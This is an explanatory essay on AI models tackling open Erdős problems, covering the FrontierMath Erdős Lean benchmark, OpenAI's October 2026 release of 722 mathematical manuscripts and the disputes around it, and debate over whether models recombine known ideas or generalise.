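The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, some forgotten curiosities and others central to their fields. AI systems began solving some of them in 2025 and 2026, but laboratories usually announced their successes without saying what else they had tried. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, OpenAI's models first "solved" ten Erdős problems mostly by finding existing solutions in the literature.

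*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a more controlled test, set up for the research organisation Epoch AI. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main catalogue of Erdős problems, chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered especially interesting and difficult. A human solution to any of them would have merited a paper in a high-level journal. The model has to write a complete proof or disproof in Lean. The checker accepts only a proof or disproof of the exact statement set in advance, so a model cannot succeed by proving something similar or by redefining a term to make the conjecture trivial.

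Each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It could use standard mathematical software and an offline collection of papers from 2022 or earlier, but had no internet access or human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch also gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved 5 of the 68 problems, at a total cost of more than $220,000. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports these results separately from the benchmark score because the conditions varied.

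| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and is probably the oldest of Erdős's problems that was still open. It concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Earlier mathematicians had found sets whose largest member is about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra proved that this multiple of 2ⁿ can be as small as one likes if n is large enough, so the conjecture is false.

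The two problems that Astra solved in the benchmark run were also solved in all other attempts. On a first reading, Adamczewski and Bloom think the successful attempts contained three distinct arguments for each problem. These successes were therefore not a few lucky guesses among many. Most of the other problems seem to be well beyond the model's reach at these budgets, since all 172 completed attempts on 56 of them failed.

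The scores may considerably understate the model's mathematical ability, because the model must also translate its argument into Lean. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026, the written proof was 18 pages long. The later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem not yet in the Lean library.

Nobody knew a solution to any of the 68 problems in August 2026, so no model could have memorised one. But an unsolved problem can still be close to the training data. Adamczewski and Bloom describe contamination as a spectrum, from copying a published solution to combining known techniques in ways that count as legitimate research. They note that a small change to an existing method, which everyone had missed, may solve even a famous problem, and that experts may need time to recognise whether an idea is really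 new. Success on these problems therefore shows that models can find answers nobody knew, but not how much their methods differ from known ones.

More solutions followed within weeks. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

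On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results in many branches of mathematics. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If each group corresponds to one problem, the success rate was roughly 9%. This rate can't be compared with Astra's 3%, because the problems were different, the model was newer, and OpenAI did not publish its prompts or say which problems the model had failed to solve.

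The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*.

At the end of November, about 42% of the main results had a machine-checked proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. A few withdrawals among hundreds of papers do not undermine the whole release, but experts have had little time to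 read the papers, so the number of errors found so far is a poor guide to how many remain.

People still need to check whether the formal statement in a Lean proof means what the paper claims. In September, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean version did not match the written paper. Hansen still thinks that the Lean code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI suggested that its models may have found two different proofs. Epoch's test largely avoids this problem because the organisers fixed the formal statements before any model tried to prove them.

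The origin of some of the ideas is also disputed. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*, researchers found that some of the October results repeated existing work. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. Outsiders cannot settle the question without seeing what the model had access to, and the answer affects how much the Navier–Stokes proof shows about generalisation.

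DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object to the release on different grounds. They argue that a theorem becomes part of mathematics only after people have read, criticised and used it, and that a flood of unreadable proofs overwhelms the limited attention available for this. A correct but unreadable proof is still just as good evidence that the model can solve new problems, but it is harder to tell how new the solution is, because somebody has to understand the proof to recognise which of its ideas are already in the literature.

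### Recombination or something more?

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, thinks language models recombine material from a vast training distribution. On this view, they can handle many subjects because people have written about so many, but they should fail on problems that no combination of existing ideas can solve. The solutions to open problems are compatible with this. For example, Quanta Magazine reports that the disproof of the unit-distance conjecture used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. The disproof recombined existing fields, but in an original and useful way, and mathematicians used related techniques on other important problems within days.

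Howard's view can explain almost any success, because every proof combines known definitions and rules of inference, just as every possible text lies in a language model's support. The view excludes nothing unless we specify which results recombination cannot reach. We could test it by training a model only on mathematics written before some important concept appeared, then giving it problems that led people to invent that concept. If the model repeatedly failed for lack of the concept while solving comparably hard problems with existing ones, Howard's view would gain strong support. A model that invented the concept would be hard to describe as merely recombining existing ones.

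Chollet cares more about how systems learn than about where their ideas come from. ARC Prize, which he co-founded, defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any human skill "as efficiently as a human can". By this definition, a system that performs well only after extensive practice at similar tasks is skilled but not very intelligent. If the strongest models still learn this way, they should do badly on each new format at first and improve once developers have trained for it. Results on the ARC-AGI series fit this pattern so far, although general improvements in the models would also raise scores over time.

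Chollet has changed his assessment of particular systems as results came in. He had long argued that language models could not adapt to real novelty, but in December 2024 he wrote that o3 showed "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models". He also reviewed the report in which ARC Prize called Astra's results "meaningful progress towards generalization" but declined to call Astra a general intelligence. The first scores on the next new format will test his original criticism better than further gains on ARC-AGI-3. If models with their normal memory available again start near zero on tasks that people find easy, the criticism will still have force.

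Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who does well at competitive programming after 10,000 hours of practice. He expects a student who does well after only 100 hours to have a better career. He suggested that developers choose training tasks with the published tests in mind, which would help explain why models do so well on tests but still make basic mistakes in ordinary work.

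This criticism is about how much practice a skill takes and how widely the skill then applies. Success on open problems does not answer it, because a model trained on far more mathematics than any person could read might solve them and still learn inefficiently. Astra's efficiency in ARC-AGI-3 is more relevant and counts against a general claim that models need more experience than people. But the games are short, and the model learns them without changing its parameters. Sutskever's claim would be easier to test by comparing how much practice a person and a model need to become reliable at a skill that takes a person months to learn, such as an unfamiliar trade.

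Researchers at the laboratories see the mathematical results as evidence that models have already passed some of these supposed limits. According to The Decoder, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI thinks models are moving from recombining existing knowledge to producing new mathematics. He has a good case that they can do more than reproduce known solutions. If he is also right that they are starting to produce new mathematics, they should increasingly contribute concepts and methods that experts recognise as new, and begin to solve problems where existing techniques don't obviously apply.

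Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, disputes that this has happened in one prominent case. In October, OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, exists as a rigorous mathematical structure. After a committee of physicists released the 1,147-page manuscript, Woit wrote in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that he saw few of the new ideas the subject needs. He had looked only briefly at some of the material, and he is a strong critic of OpenAI's publicity, so his judgement is not conclusive.

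Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even correct and original proofs on their test show only an ability to solve problems, whereas much of research consists of finding the right question. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspected OpenAI's model had itself posed some of the problems in the October release, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the model did choose those questions, and mathematicians find them fruitful, that would be better evidence for Bubeck's view than many more solutions to problems that people had already posed.
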